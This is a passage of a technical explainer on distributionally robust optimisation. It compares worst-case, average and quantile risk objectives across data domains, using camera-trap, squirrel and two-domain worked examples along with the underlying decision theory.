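# Distributionally robust optimisation: training a model for the worst case over a set of data distributions

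## Risk, domains and the distribution over distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of choosing a machine-learning model, or making any other decision, when nobody knows exactly which probability distribution future data will follow. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the available data. DRO considers a set of distributions the data might follow and picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the worst of them. The idea comes from statistics and operations research. Its main use in machine learning is to guard against the common failure where a model with good average accuracy does badly in one hospital, at one location or on one group of people.

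### Loss, risk and the usual assumption

A model with parameters θ takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a label y, such as a species. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) scores a single prediction, and lower is better. The simplest loss for a classifier is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Neural networks are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. This loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

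The risk of a model is its expected loss on data from a distribution P:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody has P, only a sample from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) therefore chooses the θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i).

A classifier that mislabels 80 of 1,000 training photographs has an empirical risk of 0.08 under the 0-or-1 loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the theory behind minimising this risk comes from stochastic programming. This branch of mathematics dates from the 1950s and is used to find the decision with the best expected result under one known distribution.

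ERM makes sense if the training examples are independent draws from P and the data the model is later used on also come from P. The average loss of any given model then approaches its risk as n grows, and a low training loss is good evidence of a low loss in use, provided the model has not memorised its examples. Standard testing relies on the same assumption. If a researcher shuffles a collection of photographs and sets aside a tenth for testing, the test data follow the training distribution, so the test score does not measure performance on any other distribution.

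### One camera, one domain

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, includes iWildCam, a set of 203,029 photographs of 182 species from 323 cameras. The task is to name the animal in each photograph. Each camera is a domain, meaning one of the data distributions the model may encounter, and the photographs from camera e are draws from its distribution P_e.

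These distributions differ a good deal, because light, colour, angle, vegetation and the mix of animals all change from camera to camera. A single camera, however, photographs the same scene thousands of times. Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed in 2018 that classifiers use the fixed background as a clue to the species, as Fergus (2026) recounts in *Standing on Open Shoulders*. The clue can be strong, since Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* that certain cameras in iWildCam correlate strongly with certain species. But it is useless at a camera with a different background.

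Koh and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and gives every species equal weight. Their ERM model scored 47.0 on new photographs from cameras in its training set and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. Fergus cites an earlier study by Schneider and colleagues, on 47,279 images from Canadian parks, in which the best model identified 95.6% of animals correctly at its training locations and 68.7% at new locations.

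Newer networks have much broader training, but their accuracy is still uneven. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on biological data, at 546 camera traps without further training, giving it only the list of species to expect at each. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of the traps and lay between 50% and 80% at another 162. Part of that spread may come from differences in the species lists rather than unfamiliar scenery, since telling apart twenty similar species is harder than telling apart three. A worst-case objective treats a high risk the same way whatever its cause.

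Researchers partly decide what counts as a domain. Jeon and colleagues also found that backgrounds and species frequencies shift over time at a single site, so each month at each camera could reasonably be its own domain. Elsewhere in WILDS, the domains are hospitals, reviewers on a shopping site, or code repositories. Domains that are labelled subpopulations of a single dataset, such as online comments that mention a particular religion, are usually called groups.

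### Drawing a distribution, then drawing data

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) describes data of this kind as the outcome of two draws. The first picks a domain e from a meta-distribution Q, a probability distribution over all possible domains. The second picks examples from P_e. For the camera traps, Q describes where people put cameras and P_e describes what walks past camera e.

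A model has a separate risk in each domain, R_e(θ), which is its expected loss on draws from P_e. Because the domain is random, this risk is random even for a fixed model. For example, it might be 0.05 at most cameras and 0.6 at a few. We can summarise these risks in a single score in several ways, such as averaging them over Q. Eastwood and colleagues prefer a quantile, such as the level that the risk stays below in 95% of domains. DRO uses the maximum over a chosen set.

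In practice Q is usually unknown, and so is every P_e. Researchers have only a finite number of domains and a finite number of examples from each. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that iWildCam has 129,809 training photographs from 243 cameras and 42,791 test photographs from 48 others. That is an average of about 534 photographs per training camera.

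A shortage of examples within each domain and a shortage of domains need different remedies. Another year of photographs from the same 243 cameras would sharpen the estimate of the risk at each of them but provide very little information about a 244th. The generalisation bound proved by Eastwood and colleagues therefore has two error terms, one that vanishes as the number of examples per domain increases and another that vanishes only as the number of domains increases. A dataset can have many examples but few domains. The tumour-detection data in WILDS include 302,436 training images from only three hospitals, so they amount to three observations from Q.

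The two-level picture assumes that training and test domains come from the same Q, just as ERM assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. This assumption is weaker than ERM's, since a new camera may look unlike every camera in the training set, but it can still fail. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model trained on camera-trap images from the United States whose accuracy dropped to 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species. Canadian sites are not draws from a distribution over American ones. A method cannot avoid the problem by preparing for every conceivable domain either, because, as Eastwood and colleagues point out, good performance on the worst of all possible domains is unattainable without some restriction on how domains may differ.

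### Distribution shift and its two parts

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. Camera-trap imagery has become a standard example (*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, 2026). The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x), and either factor can change.

When P(x) changes, the inputs change, for example from photographs of grass to photographs of snow, or from daylight to night, but the correct label for each photograph stays the same. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data could therefore be the best possible model in every domain at once. Real models are limited, however, and make their errors on the kinds of input that were rare in training.

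A change in P(y given x) is harder to deal with, because the best answer for the same input can change. For example, a model might have to tell Britain's native red squirrels from invasive grey ones in blurred photographs with the background cropped out. Suppose that 90% of these photographs show red squirrels at a site where the reds survive, and 5% do at a site where the greys have taken over. A model that always answers "red" is wrong 10% of the time at the first site and 95% of the time at the second. One that always answers "grey" is wrong 90% of the time at the first and 5% at the second. No rule that uses only the photograph can be best at both sites, so whoever trains the model has to decide which site's errors matter more.

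In that example, the animals look the same everywhere and only their frequencies differ. A change in label frequencies generally alters both pieces. It changes which photographs are common and, by Bayes' rule, what an ambiguous photograph most likely shows.

### Mixtures, convex hulls and importance weights

Three terms describe how domains combine. We can illustrate them with two imaginary cameras. Camera A took 90% of the training photographs and camera B took 10%. Deer appear in 20% of A's photographs and 60% of B's.

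A mixture of domains, written Σ q_e P_e, is the distribution of an example drawn by picking domain e with probability q_e and then sampling from P_e. In the mixture of A and B with weights 0.9 and 0.1, deer appear in 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24% of photographs. Risk averages in the same way, so a model with risk 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B has risk 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 on the mixture.

The convex hull of several domains is the set of all their mixtures, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. For A and B, it contains distributions with any share of deer from 20% to 60%, but none with 70%.

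An importance weight is the ratio of an example's probability under a target distribution to its probability under the training distribution. If the target has equal shares from both cameras, a photograph from B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a photograph from A gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Multiplying each training loss by its weight and averaging gives 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is the model's risk on the target. Reweighting therefore lets us estimate a model's risk on a target distribution, or train for that distribution, without sampling from it.

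Importance weighting works only where the training data have some coverage. Koh and colleagues write the training and test distributions as mixtures of the same list of domains with different weights. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions change, so the importance weights exist. In domain generalisation, the test domains are new, such as a camera that supplied no training images. Their training weight is zero, so the ratio of test weight to training weight is undefined, and no reweighting of the old cameras reproduces the new one. Any protection then depends on the new camera resembling some mixture of the old ones closely enough.

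### Origins

The worst-case rule predates machine learning. The statistician Abraham Wald outlined it in a 1939 paper and gave the general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). He considered an experimenter who must make a decision knowing only that the true distribution belongs to a certain class. He defined risk as the expected loss plus the expected cost of the experiments. If the experimenter also has a probability distribution over the class, which corresponds to Q, a decision with the lowest average risk is a natural optimum. Wald held that in many problems this distribution does not exist or is unknown, and he considered it reasonable in those cases to minimise the maximum risk. (For payoffs instead of losses, this is the maximin rule: choose the option whose worst payoff is largest.) He treated the problem as a game against Nature, though he conceded that Nature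 hardly aims to maximise the experimenter's risk. He also proved that, under weak conditions, the minimax decision has the lowest average risk for one particular distribution over the class, called the least favourable distribution.

In 1958, Herbert Scarf applied the worst-case idea to a newsvendor who must order papers before knowing the demand, and who knows only its mean and variance. Scarf looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. If a paper costs 1 and sells for 5, unsold papers are worthless, and demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the vendor should order 115. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call Scarf "arguably the first" to take this approach, and credit Delage and Ye (2010) with the name DRO.

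Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set like Scarf's always contains some that ample data would rule out. In 2013 Ben-Tal and four colleagues built the set around the data, using a divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Their set contains every distribution whose divergence from a reference distribution, usually the observed sample, is within a chosen radius. If the radius is zero, only the observed sample remains and the problem is ERM again.

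Machine learning researchers came to these ideas in several ways. Kuhn and colleagues describe results showing that popular regularisers, which penalise overly complicated models, can be interpreted as protection against a worst-case distribution. Other researchers wanted models that work equally well on every subpopulation, and by the end of 2020 Koh and colleagues were using a group version of DRO as one of their standard baselines. Different fields call the set over which the worst case is taken a perturbation set, an ambiguity set or an uncertainty set. Kuhn and colleagues are stricter than most, and use "uncertainty set" only for a set of parameter values and "ambiguity set" only for a set of distributions.

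## The worst-case objective, step by step

DRO chooses the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over P in U of E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ],

where U is the perturbation set, the collection of distributions the model has to be ready for. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)] is the risk of one model on one distribution. The maximum finds the distribution in U where that model does worst, which gives the model a single score, its worst-case risk. The minimum then picks the model with the lowest score.

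Suppose there are three models to choose from and U contains two cameras, A and B.

| Model | Risk on A | Risk on B | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

DRO picks model 2, although it isn't the best model for either camera. Minimising the pooled average would instead pick model 1 if camera A supplied 90% of the photographs. Choosing model 2 guarantees that the risk is at most 0.30 as long as the data follow some distribution in U.

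### The learner and the adversary

Researchers often describe this objective as a zero-sum game between the learner and an adversary, often called nature, which stands for the maximum in the objective. The learner picks θ, then the adversary looks at θ and picks a distribution P from U. The learner loses the risk of θ on P, and the adversary gains the same amount. The order of moves matters, as Kuhn and colleagues stress. The learner's model has to hold up against every distribution in U, while the adversary only has to find a bad distribution for one model.

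The adversary picks a distribution, whereas in robust optimisation, a related method, it picks the single worst example. Rahimian and Mehrotra note that the two methods coincide if U contains every distribution over the possible examples. The adversary can then put all the probability on one example, so under the 0-or-1 loss, a classifier that gets even one possible photograph wrong has a worst-case risk of 1.

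### From a list of domains to all their mixtures

Let U be a list of domains. The worst-case risk of a model is then the largest of its risks R_e(θ). Now enlarge U so that it also contains every mixture Σ q_e P_e of those domains. The adversary has infinitely many new options, but none of them helps:

max over q of Σ q_e R_e(θ) = max over e of R_e(θ).

The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on the domains, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The adversary can reach that maximum by giving the worst domain a weight of 1. For model 1 above, the risk on a mixture with a share q of camera B is 0.10 + 0.40q, which rises in a straight line to 0.50 at q = 1.

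With three domains, the possible weights form a triangle whose corners are the single domains. A linear function on that triangle is like a flat, tilted board, whose highest point is always at a corner (or along a whole edge, if two domains tie). With more domains, the triangle becomes a simplex, its higher-dimensional version, and the same argument applies. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to set up group DRO, in which U contains all mixtures of a finite list of groups.

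One of their datasets, Waterbirds, illustrates this. It consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, which makes four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training examples show waterbirds on land. If a model's risk is at most 0.2 in each group, its risk is at most 0.2 on any mixture of the four, even one made up mostly of waterbirds on land. The guarantee does not cover changes within a group, such as a new species of waterbird.

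The argument holds only if the score is linear in the weights, as risk is. The variance of the loss, for example, is not linear. If the loss is always 0 in one domain and always 1 in another, the variance is 0 in each domain but 0.25 in an equal mixture of the two.

The weights q are non-negative and sum to one, so they are themselves a probability distribution over domains. In other words, the adversary chooses a meta-distribution:

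min over θ of [ max over q of E[R_e(θ)] ], with e drawn from q.

A learner who knew the true meta-distribution Q and cared only about the average would minimise the average risk under Q. DRO instead minimises the average risk under the meta-distribution that is worst for the chosen model. Statisticians use the same framing. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), a paper on minimax rules, Nature chooses a probability distribution over the possible states of the world.

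### What a known meta-distribution adds

Suppose the learner does know Q. A worst-case objective uses surprisingly little of this knowledge. Eastwood and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of [ ess sup of R_e(θ) ], with e drawn from Q.

The essential supremum, or ess sup, is the smallest number t such that the risk is at most t with probability 1. It is the ordinary maximum, except that it ignores domains that have zero probability under Q.

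Suppose a model has a risk of 0.05 at forest cameras and 0.6 at snow cameras. The essential supremum is 0.6 whether snow cameras make up 50% of all cameras, 1%, or one in a million. It falls to 0.05 only when their share is exactly zero. The essential supremum therefore depends only on the support of Q, meaning the domains that can occur at all, and not on how often each occurs. The adversary can give any of those domains as much weight as it likes.

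Eastwood and colleagues prove that, when domains vary continuously, the essential supremum equals the ordinary maximum if the risk changes continuously from domain to domain and Q gives some probability to every small neighbourhood of domains. Suppose the domains are photographs rotated by different angles. Every exact angle has probability zero, so the essential supremum ignores any single angle. But if the model does badly at 37 degrees, it does almost as badly at nearby angles, and together those angles have positive probability. For a finite list of domains, it is enough that every domain has positive probability.

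Frequencies do affect which domains get into the training data. If one camera in a thousand stands in snow, a random sample of 243 cameras has a 78% chance of including none of them. In that case, an adversary limited to the sampled cameras cannot choose snow, so the worst-case risk the learner calculates will be too low.

### Changing the order of play

Now let the adversary move first. It commits to a mixture q, and the learner sees q before picking a model. This can only help the learner, so

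max over q of [ min over θ of Σ q_e R_e(θ) ] ≤ min over θ of [ max over q of Σ q_e R_e(θ) ].

The two sides can differ greatly. In the earlier example of blurred photographs, 90% of the squirrels are red at the red site and 5% at the grey site. The learner has two models. "Always red" has a risk of 0.10 at the red site and 0.95 at the grey site, and "always grey" has risks of 0.90 and 0.05.

If the learner moves first, it picks "always grey", which has a worst-case risk of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for "always red". If the adversary moves first and gives the grey site a share q, the risks are 0.10 + 0.85q for "always red" and 0.90 − 0.85q for "always grey". The learner then picks the rule with the smaller risk, so the adversary does best by making the two risks equal. This happens at q = 8/17, or about 47%, where both are 0.50. The learner's risk is therefore 0.40 lower when it moves second.

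Randomisation closes this gap. If the learner answers each photograph by tossing a fair coin, it is wrong half the time at both sites, so it can guarantee 0.50 even when moving first. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) describes randomised actions as a standard way to make such an objective linear in the learner's choice, whatever the losses are. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) explains the benefit as hedging, since any single action might do badly in the worst case, but someone who acts many times can spread the risk.

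Tossing the coin helps only if the adversary has to choose the site before seeing the result. Otherwise the adversary chooses the grey site when the result is "red" and the red site when it is "grey". The average risk is then 0.925, which is worse than never tossing the coin.

### When the order does not matter

Mathematicians have found general conditions under which the two orders give the same value. John von Neumann proved the first such theorem in 1928, for games in which both players may randomise over a finite list of moves. Rahimian and Mehrotra apply a later generalisation by Maurice Sion to DRO. For a finite list of domains, the following conditions are enough:

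- The possible values of θ form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two allowed values is also allowed.
- Each R_e(θ) is continuous and convex in θ, so the risk at an average of two parameter values is never above the average of their risks.
- The weights q range over a compact convex set. The set of all mixtures qualifies.

The squirrel example fails the first condition because the learner has no option halfway between "always red" and "always grey" unless it can choose between them at random.

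A saddle point is a pair (θ*, q*) from which neither player would want to move alone. For every θ and every q,

Σ q_e R_e(θ*) ≤ Σ q*_e R_e(θ*) ≤ Σ q*_e R_e(θ).

The left inequality means that no other mixture is worse for θ*, and the right one means that no other model does better on q*. So if a saddle point exists, the robust model also minimises ordinary average risk on q*, which is Wald's least favourable distribution.

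Equal values do not guarantee a saddle point, because the best value may never be reached (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023, *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*). For example, if a logistic classifier can separate all its training examples, its cross-entropy loss keeps falling towards zero as its parameters grow, so no finite θ minimises it.

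The least favourable distribution has to be hard for every model, as well as being the worst case for θ*. Shafiee and colleagues tested the effect of this extra requirement on image classification. They computed the adversary's best response to the robust classifier, and separately its saddle-point strategy. Both produced altered images that fooled the classifier, but only the saddle-point images could also fool a person.

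A learner who knows q* can simply train on that mixture if it has only one best model. In the squirrel example, however, both models and the coin have a risk of 0.50 at q = 8/17, so training on the mixture might produce "always red", whose worst-case risk is 0.95. The problem disappears if the model reports a probability and the loss is cross-entropy. Exactly half of the photographs in that mixture show red squirrels, so the single best constant prediction is a probability of one half. Its loss is 0.69 at both sites, and no other constant prediction has a lower worst-case loss.

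Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, since their risk is not convex in their parameters. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, avoid this problem by treating the learner's choice as a function from inputs to predictions instead of a list of parameters. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, and any average of two bounded functions is another bounded function. They prove that the exchange then holds for a finite list of domains, provided the loss is bounded. The adversary's best mixture is the one with the highest Bayes error, which is the lowest risk any predictor can achieve on that mixture. Under cross-entropy or squared error, ordinary training on this mixture solves group DRO if the network is flexible enough to represent the best predictor and training finds it. A real network trained on limited data will only approximate this solution.

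### Ellsberg's urns and maxmin expected utility

The worst-case objective departs from standard decision theory, which recommends that a learner settle on one probability distribution, however uncertain it is, and choose the option with the highest expected utility under that distribution. For the camera traps, the standard approach would mean guessing Q and minimising the average risk.

A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg challenges this view. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you correctly bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but prefer urn A to urn B for either colour. No single probability distribution fits these preferences. Preferring A for a bet on black implies that the probability of black in urn B is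 below one half, and preferring A for red implies the same of red, but the two probabilities must sum to one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that many reasonable people do not wish to follow the standard axioms in such cases, and that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain these choices by assuming that the person considers a set of distributions instead of one, and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose the set allows anything from 30 to 70 black balls in urn B, and utility is proportional to money. A bet on either colour from urn B is then worth $30, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

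Their main theorem shows that a person's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when they follow this rule for some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions. Three of the axioms are standard: preferences are complete and consistent, they have no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall. The other two do the distinctive work:

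- Certainty-independence: if you prefer f to g, you still do after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an option that has the same value in every state. The standard axiom demands this for mixing with any option at all.
- Uncertainty aversion: if you are indifferent between f and g, then a randomised mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

Urn B shows why the standard independence axiom is too strong for such a person. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, you win with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The coin turns two bets worth $30 each into one worth $50, just as it protected the learner against both squirrel sites. Under the standard axiom, the mixture could not be better than both bets.

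Utility is the negative of loss here, so maximising the lowest expected utility is the same as minimising the highest risk. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that if the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms imply Wald's minimax criterion.

The theorem shows that the worst-case rule is coherent, but the rule's pessimism comes from the uncertainty-aversion axiom, and someone who rejects this axiom has no reason to accept the rule. The theorem also derives the set from a person's choices, so it doesn't help an engineer decide which cameras or hospitals to include. Kuhn and colleagues cite further support from studies of financial markets, insurance and rhesus macaques, which also avoid gambles with unknown odds. These studies show how people and monkeys choose, which is only weak evidence of how they ought to choose.

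### Is the rule too cautious?

The coin is the robust answer to the squirrel problem, but probably no one would want to use it. If 95% of the photographs come from the red site, "always red" is wrong about 14% of the time, while the coin is wrong 50% of the time. Eastwood and colleagues make this objection to worst-case training in general, arguing that it tends to produce overly conservative models because the worst case is unlikely to happen.

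This is why they prefer to minimise a quantile of the risk, at some level α such as 95%. Setting α = 1 gives the worst-case objective. With a lower α, the objective depends on the frequencies in Q, but not on how far the risk exceeds the quantile in the worst domains. A model with a risk of 0.1 at 95 out of 100 cameras gets the same score whether its risk at the other five is 0.2 or 1.

Defenders of DRO can reply that the caution comes from the perturbation set, and that the learner can choose a smaller one. Suppose the learner is confident that the grey site will supply at most 20% of the photographs. The worst-case risk of "always red" is then 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.27, while that of "always grey" is still 0.90 and the coin's is still 0.50, so the robust choice is now "always red". Sagawa and colleagues similarly warn that a learner using a very general perturbation set may train a model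 for implausible distributions. They build a more realistic set by choosing groups based on prior knowledge about misleading clues, such as a bird's background.

A result from finance shows how far this reply reaches. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe coherent risk measures, which are ways of scoring an uncertain loss that have four properties:

- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the score.
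- Doubling every loss doubles the score.
- Raising losses never lowers the score.
- The score of a blend of two uncertain losses is never higher than the same blend of their scores.

Under mild technical conditions, every such measure equals the highest expected loss over some convex set of distributions. The average and the maximum are both examples, as are many measures between them. Accepting the four properties therefore means using a worst-case rule, and the only choice left is which set to use. The quantile is excluded because it can violate the fourth property.

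But a smaller set gives a weaker guarantee. If the grey site supplies 40% of the photographs instead of 20%, the risk of "always red" is 0.44, well above the guaranteed 0.27.

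## How it differs from training on the pooled data

The simplest way to train on data from several domains is to merge them and minimise the average loss. Doing so minimises the average risk over domains. If domain e has frequency Q(e), then

Σ_e Q(e) R_e(θ) = Σ_e Q(e) Σ_(x,y) P_e(x, y) ℓ(θ; x, y)

= Σ_(x,y) [Σ_e Q(e) P_e(x, y)] ℓ(θ; x, y).

The expression in square brackets is the probability of the example (x, y) in the pooled mixture, so the last line is the risk on that mixture. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) include this identity in their definition of average-case risk in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*.

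Training on pooled data ignores which domain each example came from. Suppose that 10% of all outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0. Every domain might have 10% ones, or a tenth of the domains might contain only ones and the rest only zeros. ERM solves the same problem in both cases, so it chooses the same model. That model has the same risk in every domain in the first case, but may be very bad for a tenth of the domains in the second.

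ERM depends on how much data each domain has. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) writes its objective as a sum of domain risks weighted by the number of examples, so a camera with 5,000 photographs counts a hundred times as much as one with 50. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) instead writes ERM as a plain average over domains, which gives both cameras the same weight. The identity covers both versions, but they can produce quite different models.

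### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every input, and the loss is the squared error (θ − y)². Every outcome is 0 in domain A and 1 in domain B, so the model's risk is θ² on A and (1 − θ)² on B. Domain A supplies 90% of the data.

ERM minimises 0.9θ² + 0.1(1 − θ)². The derivative, 1.8θ − 0.2(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0.1, which is the average outcome. The risk is then 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B, and the average risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

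DRO minimises the larger of the two risks, θ² on A and (1 − θ)² on B. Between 0 and 1, raising θ increases the risk on A and reduces the risk on B, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at θ = 0.5. Both risks are then 0.25, and so is their average.

If the two domains supply equal amounts of data, the pooled answer moves from 0.1 to 0.5, and if B supplies 90% of the data, it moves to 0.9. The worst-case answer stays at 0.5 because neither θ² nor (1 − θ)² depends on how much data each domain supplies.

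Which model is better depends on how common B is in future data. If B's share is s, the pooled model (θ = 0.1) has an average risk of 0.01 + 0.80s, while the robust model (θ = 0.5) has a risk of 0.25 whatever s is. The pooled model is therefore better when s is below 30%.

A model can also change each domain's share of the data. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) gives the example of voice assistants that struggle with some accents. Users with those accents become discouraged and supply less data, which makes the next model even worse for them. In the worked example, if half of B's users leave, B's share of the data falls from 10% to about 5%. The pooled answer falls to about 0.05, and the risk for the remaining B users rises from 0.81 to 0.90. The worst-case answer does not change as long as B stays on the list of domains.

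### When the two objectives agree

If a single model has the lowest possible risk on every domain, it minimises both the maximum risk and every weighted average of the risks. Such a model can exist if only the inputs differ between domains.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss that results when the best prediction for an input changes between domains. They compare a single predictor with one that also knows each example's domain. The single predictor's average loss is higher by at least the mutual information between label and domain given the input, which measures how much knowing the domain helps to predict the label. In the worked example, the domain determines the label, and the bound is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. A pooled model that gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.1 reaches this bound. The worst-case choice, a probability of one half, has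 an average loss of 0.69.

The two objectives also share a solution if the pooled optimum has the same risk M in every domain. Any other model has an average risk of at least M on the pooled data, and its largest domain risk is at least that average, so its worst-case risk is also at least M. This is why the two answers were the same when A and B supplied equal amounts of data.

A tie between only the highest risks does not guarantee that the pooled answer minimises the worst-case risk. Suppose B is two cameras, each with 5% of the data and only outcomes of 1. The pooled answer is still 0.1, and the two cameras tie for the highest risk at 0.81, but θ = 0.5 has a much lower worst-case risk.

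Słowik and Bottou note that if a network can fit every training example, worst-case training and pooled training differ little on the training data, because all the training risks are close to zero under either objective.

### The cost in average loss

ERM minimises the average training loss, so DRO can at best match it on that measure. In the worked example, DRO raises the average from 0.09 to 0.25 but lowers the worst-case risk from 0.81 to 0.25.

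Słowik and Bottou illustrate the same trade-off with a linear classifier and two subpopulations. Trained with ERM, the classifier was right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Trained with DRO, it was right on 83% and 82%. Because the minority gained 24 percentage points and the majority lost 14, DRO lowers overall accuracy here unless the minority makes up more than about 37% of the population. No single straight line could separate the classes well in both subpopulations, and a more flexible classifier might have faced a milder trade-off.

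### Between the average and the maximum

Several objectives lie between these two. One of them limits how far the adversary can concentrate its weights. Krueger and colleagues show that if each of m domains must have a weight of at least λ, the worst-case score is

(1 − mλ) max_e R_e(θ) + λ Σ_e R_e(θ).

Suppose a model is trained on a weighted sum of its risks on m domains, with the weights chosen to make that sum as large as possible. The weights must add up to 1, and each must be at least λ. Then λ = 0 gives DRO, and λ = 1/m gives the plain average over domains. Risk Extrapolation uses negative values of λ, which go beyond DRO and push the model towards equal risks across domains.

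Another option is to average the risk over the worst fraction of domains, such as the worst tenth. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called the superquantile, applied to domains. Eastwood and colleagues show that it is a form of DRO in which no domain's weight can exceed a fixed multiple of its frequency, which is ten times for the worst tenth. Including all the domains gives the ordinary average, and shrinking the fraction towards zero gives the maximum risk over domains.

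Quantile risk minimisation (QRM) is the formal version of the quantile objective that Eastwood and colleagues prefer:

minimise t over θ and t, subject to Pr[R_e(θ) ≤ t] ≥ α, with e drawn from Q.

With probability at least α, the risk on a new domain drawn from Q is no higher than the resulting t. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, and α = 0.5 gives the median. Minimising the median risk selects the same model as minimising the average if the mean and median risk are equal for every model.

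The worked example shows how differently these objectives can behave. Suppose that 90% of domains are like A and 10% are like B.

| Objective | Chosen θ | Risk on A | Risk on B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all domains | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average over the worst half | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Average over the worst fifth | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% quantile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
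| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging over a shrinking fraction of domains moves the answer gradually from 0.1 to 0.5, whereas using a quantile makes it jump. At α = 0.9, domains like A are enough to satisfy the constraint, so the model is fitted to A alone and does even worse on B than the pooled model. At any higher α, the constraint has to cover some domains like B, and the answer is 0.5. QRM therefore suits someone who wants a stated success rate over domains and can accept almost any result in the rest, but it's a poor choice if the rest are a group of people who need protection.

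### Estimating the quantile

Nobody has Q, but Eastwood and colleagues point out that the method needs only the distribution of one number, the model's risk. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the model's average loss on each training domain.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these losses.
3. Find the α-quantile of the fitted distribution.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that quantile.

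The default way to fit the distribution is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observed risk and averages the curves. Their width is proportional to the spread of the risks and shrinks slowly as the number of domains grows. For 243 cameras, the width is about 0.35 standard deviations of the risks.

Smoothing with bell curves extends the estimate past the largest risk seen in training, so it allows for new domains with a higher risk than any training domain. Without smoothing, the estimate would give those risks zero probability.

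Smoothing also changes the objective. A simpler option in the same algorithm fits a single normal curve, so the score is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 1.28 at α = 0.9 and 2.33 at α = 0.99. In the worked example with many domains, this version gives θ = 0.48 at α = 0.9, while the exact quantile gives 0. As α approaches 1, the multiple grows without limit, and so does the penalty on any difference in risk between domains. If some model has the same risk in every training domain, the method then moves towards equal risks, even if the risk in the worst training domain is higher than DRO would produce.

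### What the guarantee promises

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives a compact statement of the method's guarantee. Write q(α) for a model's true α-quantile and q̂(α) for its estimate. With high probability over the training data, every model in the class satisfies

|q(α − ε₂) − q̂(α)| ≤ ε₁.

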